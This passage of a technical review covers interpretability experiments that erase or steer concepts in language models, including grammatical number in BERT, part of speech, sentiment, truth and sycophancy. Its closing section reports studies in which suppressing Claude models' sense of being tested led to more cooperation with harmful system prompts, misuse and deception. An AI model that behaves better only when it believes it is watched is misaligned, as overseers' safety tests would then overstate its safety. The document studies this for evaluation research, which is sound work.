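They ran INLP separately on nouns, visible verbs, masked verbs, and a mixture of nouns and verbs, at every layer. They then erased grammatical number at one layer, from either the subject's vector or the masked verb's vector, and measured accuracy on the agreement task. Layer 0 in the table is BERT's vector for each word before the first layer.

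| Layer | Drop when erased at the subject (points) | Drop when erased at the verb (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 27 to 32 | 0 to 4 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy by at most 1 point, except at layer 0, where it lowered accuracy by 6 points at the subject and 3 at the verb. The drops from removing the targeted directions are about as large as they can be without reversing BERT's choices. In the similar Wikipedia sentences that Canby and colleagues used, BERT scored 98.62% and about 70% of subjects were singular. If the proportions are the same here, a model that always chose the singular verb would score about 29 points lower than BERT.

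The table shows information about grammatical number moving from the subject to the verb. Erasing it at the subject hurts BERT's predictions up to layer 8, while BERT is still collecting it from there. Erasing it at the verb hurts them only from layer 9 on, and mostly in later layers. A probe can already read number at the hidden verb almost perfectly in the middle layers, but erasing it there changes nothing because the subject can still supply it.

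At layers 7 and 8, neither erasure does much damage, which suggests that the information is in several places at once. *Language Models as Models of Language*, a 2024 review, describes supporting evidence from Hao and Linzen (2023). Using counterfactual interventions on BERT, they found that grammatical number is concentrated at the subject in early layers, spread over several words in middle layers, and concentrated at the verb in late layers.

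Lasri and colleagues directly tested how number information reaches the verb by setting attention weights to zero over a range of layers, so that one word's vector could no longer draw on another's. Cutting the hidden verb's attention to the subject lowered accuracy by at most about 10 points, and cutting it only in layers 6 to 10 caused nearly all of that loss. Cutting every word's attention to the subject lowered accuracy by up to about 40 points, with the largest loss for layers 2 to 8. Most of the number information therefore reaches the verb through other words. However, BERT would lose less than 40 points by always choosing the singular, so this cut may also have made it follow the wrong noun or disturbed it in other ways.

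### Separate encodings for nouns and verbs

Lasri and colleagues also erased the verbs' number directions from the subject and the nouns' number directions from the hidden verb. Neither erasure did any harm, so BERT relies on different directions for the number of nouns and the number of verbs.

The probes' weights fit this result. In the first six layers, the weights for nouns and verbs point in roughly opposite directions, and in later layers they are nearly perpendicular. In the lower layers, a probe trained on verbs consistently gets the grammatical number of nouns wrong. One reason may be that some words, such as "hit", are both singular nouns and plural verbs.

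The swapped erasers are also a better control than random directions because they come from the same procedure and use real labels for the same property. They leave BERT's accuracy intact when applied to the wrong kind of word, so the damage from the matching eraser is unlikely to be a side effect of INLP in general.

The eraser fitted to the mixture of nouns and verbs gave a stranger result. It harmed BERT when applied to the subject but had little effect at the hidden verb, although a single probe can read number from both kinds of word almost perfectly. A toy example shows how a mixture can mislead an eraser. Suppose that singular and plural nouns are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and singular and plural verbs are at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The best probe for the mixture uses the direction (1, 1) and makes no mistakes. Removing that direction gives these positions:

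| Word | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Singular noun | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Plural noun | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Singular verb | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Plural verb | (0, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) |

Singular nouns now coincide with plural verbs, so a new probe trained on nouns and verbs together scores 50% and INLP stops. But a later layer can still classify every verb correctly by using only the verb's second entry. This could explain why the mixed eraser spared the verb, though not why it harmed the subject. Fitting a separate eraser for each kind of word avoids this problem.

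### Syntax in GPT-style models

Researchers have run fewer erasure tests of syntax on GPT-style models, which read from left to right and predict the next word, than on BERT, which sees the words on both sides of a gap. The *LEACE* paper used concept scrubbing to erase part of speech, as labeled by an automatic tagger, at every layer of seven GPT-style models from the LLaMA and Pythia families. The measure is the average number of bits a model needs to encode one byte of text, so lower is better. SAL is an earlier linear eraser that doesn't adjust for correlations between the entries of the representation. The last column is the score of a predictor that uses only each token's frequency.

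| Model | Intact | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

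Erasing part of speech with LEACE raises LLaMA 7B's loss by 1.04 bits per byte, which makes a five-letter word about 37 times less probable on average. The paper considers the results strong evidence that these models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. It also concludes that SAL damages other useful information, so using SAL alone would have overestimated this reliance.

LEACE may also lead to an overestimate of how much a model relies on part of speech. After the erasure, three of the four Pythia models did worse than the predictor that ignores context. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still represent the topic and much else, so part of this damage must come from running a frozen model on altered inputs at every layer. The random control can't measure that damage because it removes fewer than 20 directions, a tiny share of the representation in the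 larger models.

The importance of part of speech thus carries over from BERT, at least roughly. This experiment doesn't test the findings about particular words and layers, because it reports one score for all text and erases at all layers at once.

For grammatical number, Guerner and colleagues used LEACE to find a single direction in the vector from which a model predicts its next word. They studied GPT-2 large and Llama 2 on English verbs, and a French GPT-2 on the gender of adjectives. Their erasure ratio is

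$$1 - \frac{I_q(C; H_\perp)}{I(C; H)}$$

where I(C; H) is the information that the full representation holds about the property C, and I_q(C; H⊥) is the information left in the remainder once they have paired concept parts and remainders independently. A ratio of 1 means complete erasure. Encapsulation is the share of the information that the removed direction holds by itself, and stability is the share of other information about the next word that survives.

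| Property and model | Erasure | Encapsulation | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number, GPT-2 large | 0.78 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Verb number, Llama 2 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| Adjective gender, French GPT-2 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.95 |

Erasing one direction removes over three quarters of the information about verb number and leaves other information intact (the value above 1 is presumably estimation error). Changing the representation along this direction also controlled whether both English models produced singular or plural verbs. The same approach did not work for French gender, so a single direction doesn't capture every grammatical property equally well.

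The BERT finding that carries over most clearly is that models use a linear encoding of number. *Language Models as Models of Language* treats such interventions as preliminary evidence that language models represent syntactic features. But Guerner and colleagues tested only the next verb's number in the final vector. They did not test whether these models encode noun number separately, or when the information moves from noun to verb.

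*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) applied concept scrubbing to grammatical relations between words, in models trained for translation and for semantic parsing, which converts sentences into a formal representation of their meaning. It concludes that most of the syntactic information these models use is linear. To check the erasure, it trained a linear probe on the encoder's final layer and measured the percentage of sentences in which the probe labelled every word correctly. This was 0% in almost all cases and at most 9.7%.

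This check is easier to pass than it sounds, because a probe that labeled each word correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, would label a whole 20-word sentence correctly only about 1% of the time. A linear probe also can't detect nonlinear traces, so the case for linear encoding depends on how much the models' performance fell after erasure.

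## What erasure tests have found about meaning and other concepts

Five of the six properties that Elazar and colleagues erased from BERT concern grammar. The sixth, the named-entity label, depends on what a word refers to. Since then, researchers have run similar tests on idioms, sentiment and truth, and Anthropic has tried to suppress its models' representations of being tested.

### Named entities in BERT

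Elazar and colleagues erased the entity labels with INLP after BERT's last layer and measured word prediction.

| Measure | Unmasked | Masked |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy before erasure (%; majority baseline 86.09) | 93.53 | 90.68 |
| Directions removed | 133 | 95 |
| Word accuracy, intact (%) | 94.00 | 57.71 |
| Word accuracy, entity labels erased (%) | 83.14 | 48.39 |
| Word accuracy, random directions removed (%) | 92.56 | 56.88 |
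| Word accuracy, true labels given back (%) | 96.06 | 60.35 |
| KL divergence, erased / random | 1.24 / 0.08 | 1.39 / 0.10 |

Erasure caused a drop about 9 points larger than random removal did in both settings. Random removal deletes at least as many dimensions as INLP does, so the number of lost dimensions can't explain the gap.

Restoring the entity labels raised accuracy above the intact model's, but retraining the output layer adds a few points by itself. Phrase boundaries are a fairer comparison, because Elazar and colleagues tested them on the same text and erasing them did almost no damage. After phrase starts were restored, accuracy was 96.96% unmasked and 60.97% masked. Restoring entity labels brought accuracy within a point of both figures, so nearly all of the drop after erasing entity labels came from losing the labels or something they can help rebuild.

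Erasing entity information may also have made BERT worse at guessing words outside any entity. If the most common label is the one for such words, only 13.91% of words belong to an entity. If BERT guesses those words as well as any others when they are hidden, they contribute about 8.0 points of its 57.71% accuracy before erasure. Erasure lowered accuracy by 9.32 points, so even getting every entity word wrong wouldn't explain the whole drop. The errors on ordinary words needn't be a side effect. A model that can't tell names from other words may put a name where an ordinary word belongs, just as BERT put content words in place of function words after losing part of speech.

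The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. INLP removed 133 directions when 18 would have been enough, and the re-run with mean projection and LEACE left out entities because the data were unavailable. For coarse part of speech in the unmasked setting, the drop was about 21 points with INLP but 7 with mean projection. If the entity drop shrank by the same proportion, it would be about 4 points instead of 11.

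### Removing attention heads from GPT-2

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, also found that entities matter for word prediction, but they removed parts of the network instead of directions. They studied GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

Their probe is a prompt. To find the entity type of "Disney" in a sentence, they give GPT-2 the sentence, a separator, the word "Disney" and an end marker, and read the type from the model's next-word prediction. They train only a prefix of 200 vectors placed before the prompt. This probe reached 93.81% accuracy on entities, compared with 87.81% for a linear probe. On a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, it scored 15.91%, the same as always guessing the most common type, while the linear probe scored 29.81%. The prompt therefore seems to learn less of the task by itself than the linear probe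 does.

Next, they searched for the 96 heads that best preserve the probe's accuracy, and called these the essential heads for that property. They removed these heads from GPT-2, leaving 48, and measured the loss on Wikipedia text. The intact model has a loss of 3.42, and a control that keeps 48 random heads has a loss of 6.94.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Loss without its essential heads | Loss above the random control |
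|---|---|---|---|
| Named entity | 93.81 | 7.64 | 0.70 |
| Coreference (whether two phrases refer to the same thing) | 90.54 | 7.39 | 0.45 |
| Part of speech | 94.28 | 7.21 | 0.27 |
| Phrase type | 86.66 | 7.17 | 0.23 |
| Semantic role (who did what to whom) | 85.46 | 7.04 | 0.10 |

Removing the entity heads raised the loss by 4.22, but removing random heads raised it by 3.52, so general damage could account for five sixths of the increase. Assuming the loss uses natural logarithms, the intact model gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 1 in 31. This falls to about 1 in 1,000 with random heads removed and 1 in 2,100 with the entity heads removed, so the experiment compares two badly damaged models.

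Each figure averages five runs, but without the spread between runs it is hard to tell whether a gap of 0.10 is meaningful. The five experiments also remove many of the same heads, since any two sets of 96 heads out of 144 share at least 48. The gap for entities is the largest and probably real, but the order of the other properties could easily change.

Li and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy doesn't reflect a property's importance. Their numbers only weakly support this, because the two rankings in the table have a rank correlation of 0.7. Five properties are too few to settle the question.

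Removing heads and erasing directions also test different things. Removing an attention head stops it from carrying any information between words, but leaves the information already in each word's vector. For example, GPT-2's vector for "Disney" identifies the word from the start, which may be enough to tell that Disney is a company. Erasing directions deletes one kind of information from the vectors it edits and leaves the network's parts intact.

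Li and colleagues checked their removal by running the prompt on the remaining 48 heads. Accuracy on entities fell to 4.50%, far below the 15.91% that a constant answer would score, which they take as a sign that the model can no longer predict the property. But the prompt works only if heads carry the answer from the earlier words to the end marker. The failure may mean that the remaining heads no longer do this, while the entity type is still readable at "Disney". Carrying information forward could also help predict any text that refers back to something earlier, which may be why entities and coreference ranked highest. Li and colleagues acknowledge that removing a property's heads may remove other information too, and they treat the loss only as an indicator of relative importance.

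### Idioms in machine translation

An idiom such as "kick the bucket" means something that its words don't, so a translation model must either paraphrase it or translate it word for word. *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?* (Dankers, Lucas and Titov, 2022) used amnesic probing to study this choice in seven models that translate English into Dutch, German, Swedish, Danish, French, Italian and Spanish.

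They drew sentences from a corpus of English idioms and labelled each translation automatically. A translation counted as word for word if it contained a literal translation of one of the idiom's key words, and otherwise as a paraphrase. Native or fluent speakers checked samples of the labels. For figurative idioms labelled as paraphrases, they agreed with the label in 75% to 88% of cases, depending on the language. The models translated 76% to 82% of figurative idioms word for word.

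The experiment ran as follows.

1. Train 50 rounds of INLP probes to distinguish figurative idioms that the model will paraphrase from those it will translate word for word. The probes read the vectors of the idiom's own words in the encoder, the half of the network that processes the English sentence.
2. Take idioms that the probes did not see in training and that the model had paraphrased.
3. Erase what the probes found from those idioms' words, in the encoder's starting vectors and first four layers.
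4. Translate again, and for each idiom record the share of its paraphrases that became word-for-word translations.

For comparison, they repeated the procedure with a property that should matter less, whether the idiom's words are more or less frequent than average.

| Target language | Became word for word, paraphrase information erased (%) | Became word for word, word frequency erased (%) |
|---|---|---|
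| Dutch | 36 | 34 |
| German | 33 | 33 |
| Swedish | 27 | 27 |
| Danish | 32 | 27 |
| French | 37 | 30 |
| Italian | 39 | 34 |
| Spanish | 40 | 30 |

Before the erasure, the Danish model translated "across the board" with an idiom meaning "over the whole line". Afterwards, it wrote "across the board of directors". The German model first translated "broken new ground" as taking new paths, then replaced the paths with literal ground. The rest of the sentence mostly stayed the same. The old and new translations had BLEU scores of 68 to 78 when compared with each other, on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures the overlap between two texts.

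The erasure clearly changes how the models treat idioms, but the comparison with word frequency weakens any claim about which information matters. Across the seven languages, erasing the paraphrase information changed about 35% of paraphrases on average, and erasing frequency changed about 31%. Dankers and colleagues conclude that idiomatic translations are brittle, and that a model falls back on a literal translation when it loses information. This seems right, since the models already translate about four idioms in five literally, and any disturbance of an idiom's vectors might push them towards a literal translation.

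Frequency may also correlate with paraphrasing, because a model needs to have seen an idiom often enough to learn its meaning. The frequency eraser would then remove some of the same information, making the comparison too strict. Removing random directions would separate these explanations, as would running the erasure on idioms that the model had translated literally. If the erasure disturbs the vectors in general, few of those translations should turn into paraphrases, whereas removing a signal that determines whether the model paraphrases should affect both groups.

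The erased property is also close to the behaviour being tested. Every idiom in the probes' training data was figurative, so the probes learned to predict which translation the model would choose, not whether an idiom was figurative. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the models first recognise figurative language and then use that to choose a translation.

As with grammatical number, the choice of layers matters. Separate probes for whether an idiom was figurative or literal became more accurate up to the encoder's top layer, but erasure worked best in the lower layers, and including the sixth layer made it much less effective. Erasure also made the idiom's words attend less to one another and more to the surrounding sentence, as they do when a phrase is literal. Dankers and colleagues take this as evidence of a causal connection. But on average, at least 60% of paraphrases remained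 after erasure in every language, and they infer that the models don't encode figurativeness only linearly.

### Sentiment

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) tested whether a single direction represents the difference between positive and negative feeling. They looked for this direction using short templates such as "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it", filled with either positive or negative words.

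Five methods found similar directions for sentiment in GPT-2 small. One took the difference between the average activations for positive and negative adjectives, and another used the weights of a linear probe. Any two of the five directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.73, compared with at most 0.024 between any of them and a random direction. The sentiment direction also reflects how context changes a word's meaning. In "You never fail", the component along this direction at "fail" starts out negative and becomes positive after a few layers, once the model has taken "never" into account.

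The erasure experiment tested Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on one-sentence film reviews. The researchers added "Review Sentiment:" after each review and compared the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. They kept only reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy before erasure was 100%.

| Intervention | Accuracy (%) | Fall in the score gap between the right and wrong answers |
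|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | none |
| Sentiment direction erased at every word and layer | 62 | 71% |
| Random directions erased at every word and layer | over 99 | under 1% |
| Sentiment direction erased at commas only | 82 | 18% |
| Whole comma vectors replaced by the average comma vector | 81 | 17% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the intact model scores 50 points above chance. Erasing the direction everywhere removes 38 of those points (76%), while erasing it only at commas removes 18 (36%).

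A comma has no sentiment of its own. To explain the result, the researchers propose that the model gathers a clause's sentiment at the punctuation that follows it and reads it from there later. The last row of the table supports this. Replacing the entire comma vector does about as much damage as removing only the sentiment direction, so almost everything that commas contribute to this task seems to lie along that direction.

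The researchers found the same pattern by swapping information instead of erasing it. In stories such as "John hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible", the model had to predict whether John would feel excited or nervous about a party. Replacing the vectors that attention heads read from the whole phrase with those from a story of the opposite mood lowered the gap between the two answers' scores by 75%. Replacing only the words before the comma lowered it by 38%, and replacing only the commas by 37%. When 22 irrelevant tokens followed each preference, the full stop mattered 15% more than the phrase it closed. Amnesic probing that edits only emotional words would therefore miss much of the sentiment the model uses.

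The random control is weak, because one random direction holds very little of a representation with 2,560 numbers. The choice of direction also needs care. The researchers erased the one found by distributed alignment search. This method learns the direction along which swapping values between a positive and a negative sentence changes the model's answer the most, rather than training a probe to read sentiment.

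The choice of direction matters a great deal. In a smaller Pythia model, swapping values along this direction reversed 53.5% of the predictions on film reviews, compared with 16.8% for a linear probe's direction, 17.4% for the difference between averages, and 0.6% for a random direction. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model relies on a linear representation of sentiment, but the 38-point drop doesn't estimate the effect of erasing an ordinary probe's direction. Tigges and colleagues warn that alignment search can overfit a dataset or push representations outside their normal range. Since they trained the direction on templates and tested it on real reviews, overfitting to the templates can't fully explain the result.

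Results for emotion in spoken language are less clear. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) used LEACE on two models that accept speech, Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, to test whether they depend on an internal version of the transcript. On MELD, which tests emotion recognition in dialogue, erasing acoustic information lowered both models' performance, but so did random erasure, so the drop cannot be clearly attributed to the loss of acoustic information. The study concludes that representations of emotion may be fragile to any disturbance and advises caution in interpreting LEACE's effects on this task.

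The same study shows that the effect of erasure depends on what the probe can detect. One probe looked for characters in time order, which Qwen2-Audio represents clearly from its first layer and Ultravox barely represents there. Erasing what this probe found affected Qwen2-Audio but not Ultravox. The null result for Ultravox shows only that this eraser had little to remove, since Ultravox represents text in a more distributed form.

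### Erasing, flipping and subtracting

Studies of large language models often describe quite different edits as "ablating" or "suppressing" a concept. If u is a direction of length 1 and x is a representation, the three most common edits are

$$x - (x\cdot u)\,u, \qquad x - 2(x\cdot u)\,u, \qquad x - \alpha u$$

The first erases the component along u, the second flips its sign, and the third subtracts a fixed amount α from it. Suppose a prompt that looks like a test has a component of 3 along u, an ordinary prompt has 0.5, and α is 3.

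| Edit | Test prompt | Ordinary prompt | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Erase | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip | −3 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Subtract 3 | 0 | −2.5 | 2.5 |

Subtracting leaves the gap unchanged, so a new linear probe could separate the two prompts as well as before. The edit moves every prompt towards "not a test" but doesn't remove the information. It is a form of steering, whereas amnesic probing tests what happens when the information is missing.

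Steering a model by adding a vector often changes its behaviour when erasure does not. *Many Are My Names* (2026) studied the features that sparse autoencoders find in language models. In a preliminary check, deleting a single feature rarely changed the behaviour it was known to be tied to. The researchers offer two reasons. The autoencoder may split one concept among several features, so the others still carry it. The model may also read the same information at several words and derive it again from the ones that remain. Steering avoids both problems because it strengthens a signal instead of removing one of several copies, but for that reason it can't show that the model needs the feature.

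*Value Entanglement* (2026) studied how language models represent moral, grammatical and economic value by measuring the correlation between a model's ratings and human ratings. Erasing the morality direction gave no reliable results, so the researchers flipped it instead, which they call double ablation. This consistently reduced the correlation with human moral ratings.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose four actions have moral values of −2, −1, 1 and 2, and the model's rating adds up two copies of that value, one of them along u. Its ratings are −4, −2, 2 and 4. Erasing one copy gives −2, −1, 1 and 2, which still correlate perfectly with the true values, so the test detects no effect. Flipping that copy cancels the other, and all four ratings become 0. A result like this shows that the model reads the direction, but not that the model would fail without it.

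INLP can also supply directions for steering. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) used a variant of it to find directions for truth in the language model Llama-8B, some specific to one kind of truthfulness and one shared by all kinds. On 1,024 factual questions, steering with most of the specific directions made the model favour true answers more, with an average gain of 0.05 on the paper's measure. Steering with the shared direction made it do worse, and the specific direction for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) hurt even more. The useful directions made wrong answers less probable and left the probability of right answers unchanged. These experiments show which directions can change the model's answers, but they don't test whether the model needs any of them.

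### Truth and falsehood

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) erased a truth direction by projecting a probe's direction out of the representations at layer 20. This flipped 18.1% of the model's answers about statements.

The study also used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to break the direction's effect into parts. Removing the 16 features that both line up with the probe and strongly influence the output flipped 12.1% of answers, about two thirds of the full effect. Removing the 16 that line up best with the probe, regardless of their influence, flipped only 6.8%, and removing random features flipped 0.7%. The features that make a probe accurate are therefore not always the ones that drive the model's answers.

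An 18.1% flip rate is a little over a third of what complete dependence on this direction would produce. If a model always answered correctly on an even mix of true and false statements, and erasure left it guessing or always giving the same answer, about half of its answers would change. The model may rebuild the information after layer 20 or store it elsewhere. The random-feature control is also weak, because erasing a feature that is inactive on a statement changes nothing. Random features about as active on these statements as the erased direction would make a fairer comparison.

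*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) studied 25 prompts for which the representations of the language model Minerva-7B contained the true answer but the model didn't output it. A linear probe could detect falsehood, most accurately about a third of the way through the network. Removing the probe's direction at every word, in every layer of a later band, restored the true answer in none of the 25 prompts. Removing a direction tied to the false word that the model was about to output restored it in 11.

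With only 25 prompts, no successes is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. The 11 successes from the other edit make this null result much more informative, because they show that a suitable edit in the same layers can bring the true answer back. The experiment suggests only that the probe's direction isn't what suppresses the true answer. The model could still use its representation of falsehood for something else, such as deciding when to correct a user. The probe also worked best in layers before the ones the researchers edited, so the model may already have used the information by then.

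*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) also reports a null result. Removing a probe's direction for truth didn't change the model's behaviour, but new probes could still read truth from what remained. At layer 24, the readability score stayed between 0.91 and 1.00. At layer 32, it fell to about 0.6 when the researchers removed 2, 4 or 8 directions, but only two of those cases met the study's own standard for successful removal. The study calls the result uninterpretable rather than negative, because unchanged behaviour is evidence only if the erasure worked.

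It also correctly infers that truth isn't confined to the single direction it removed. Removing the difference between the class averages is enough to erase a binary property linearly, so truth's survival suggests that the procedure picked other directions or fitted them on different text, not that truth takes up many dimensions.

Failing to account for rescaling can produce the same symptom. Researchers often rescale each entry of the representation to a standard deviation of 1 before training a probe, so the probe's weights apply to the rescaled space. *Refit the Probe* converts them back before erasure by dividing each weight by the entry's original standard deviation. Suppose two entries have standard deviations of 10 and 1, and the probe gives both a weight of 1. The probe's direction in the original space is (0.1, 1), which has a cosine of only 0.77 with (1, 1), so erasing (1, 1) leaves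 part of the probe's signal in place.

*Refit the Probe* also found that removing the probe's direction did more damage than removing any of 200 variance-matched random directions (p ≤ 0.005), although the target property was still readable afterwards. It is therefore risky to attribute such damage to losing the property.

### Giving in to the user

Erasure has also been used to study whether a model sticks to a correct answer. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) looked for a direction that represents giving in, across eight models from two families. It reports that the direction is causally important in the models where it passes strong validation checks. In those models, the researchers projected the direction out at three points in every layer so that no part of the network could write to it.

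Such an intervention also changes the model's first answer, before the model faces any pressure to give in. The researchers therefore compared only questions that the model answered correctly both with and without the edit, so that a loss of knowledge would not be mistaken for a change in firmness. But this selects questions by the edit's own effect, and the remaining questions may be the ones on which the model was most confident.

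The study ran five conversations on each of 100 questions, and conversations about the same question tend to turn out alike. The researchers therefore estimated uncertainty by resampling whole questions 2,000 times. This was a useful precaution, because resampling individual conversations would have treated all 500 as independent observations.

As a negative control, they also erased the direction in a model where it had failed validation. A change in behaviour there would mean that the edit disturbs models in a generic way. This control is stricter than erasing a random direction in one respect, because the rejected direction comes from the same fitting procedure. But it comes from a different model, which may be more or less sensitive to any edit, so also erasing a random direction in the same model would still be useful.

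### Awareness of being tested

If a model can tell that it is being tested, it may behave better than it would in real use, and safety tests would then make it look safer than it is. Researchers have tried to measure this by weakening the model's internal representation of being tested and checking whether its behaviour gets worse. Most of these experiments subtract vectors, which is steering rather than erasure.

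*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that linear probes on open models could separate evaluation prompts from real ones, with an AUROC of up to 0.86, before any change appeared in behaviour. The researchers then steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layers 4, 9 and 15 along the difference between the two kinds of prompt. On one benchmark, this lowered the model's AUROC for telling tests from real use by up to 0.123. On another, it made the model label every real prompt as an evaluation. Matched random vectors reproduced none of these effects.

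Steering also changed how often the model complied with harmful requests, by 7.5 points on 200 prompts. The model complied less when pushed towards "deployment" and more when pushed towards "evaluation", the opposite of what the worry about testing would predict. The random control makes general disruption an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that awareness of testing caused the change, because a difference between two sets of prompts also captures any other way they differ, such as their topic or style.

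Anthropic reports similar experiments in its system cards, which describe how it tested each Claude model. According to *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, Transformer's article about that model's 2025 card, representations such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training. They were also active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. When researchers suppressed these representations by steering, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more.

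For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic monitored similar features on a subset of training transcripts and saw no substantial increase in those related to evaluation awareness. The same document reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which an early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested in 12.7% of cases without reasoning, compared with 26.5% for Sonnet 4.5. But when asked directly, it was 2 to 3% more accurate at telling tests from real use. How often a model mentions a test is therefore a poor measure of whether it can recognise one.

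That matters for the steering experiments, because a fall in mentions is often the first sign that an intervention has worked. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi notes from the model's card that steering reduced the awareness of being tested that the model expressed, but had much less effect on awareness it didn't express. This fits how subtraction works, since it can make a model less likely to say that something is a test while leaving tests and real prompts as distinguishable as before.

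Anthropic found that suppressing the representations in Opus 4.6 modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful system prompts and with misuse, and had limited effects on other tests. It ran a comparable experiment on Claude Opus 4.7 with three vectors and again described the overall effect as modest, though slightly larger than before on measures of deception.

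Anthropic gives two interpretations of the Opus 4.6 result. The model may be more willing to take part in harmful misuse in real use than the tests suggest. Or asking whether a situation is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, and it would do the same in real use. The second interpretation raises the problem of correlated properties again, since an artificial-looking request and a malicious one may share many features. Comparing the real vector with a random one can't show which interpretation is right, because both predict that the real vector will have a larger effect.

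As thezvi remarks, the second reading should not be hard to test. One way would be to apply the same vectors to real misuse attempts that the model shows no sign of treating as tests. If the model also became more willing to help with those, the vectors would be reducing its general caution, and the rise in misbehaviour during evaluations would be much weaker evidence about whether the model behaves better when it thinks it is being watched.
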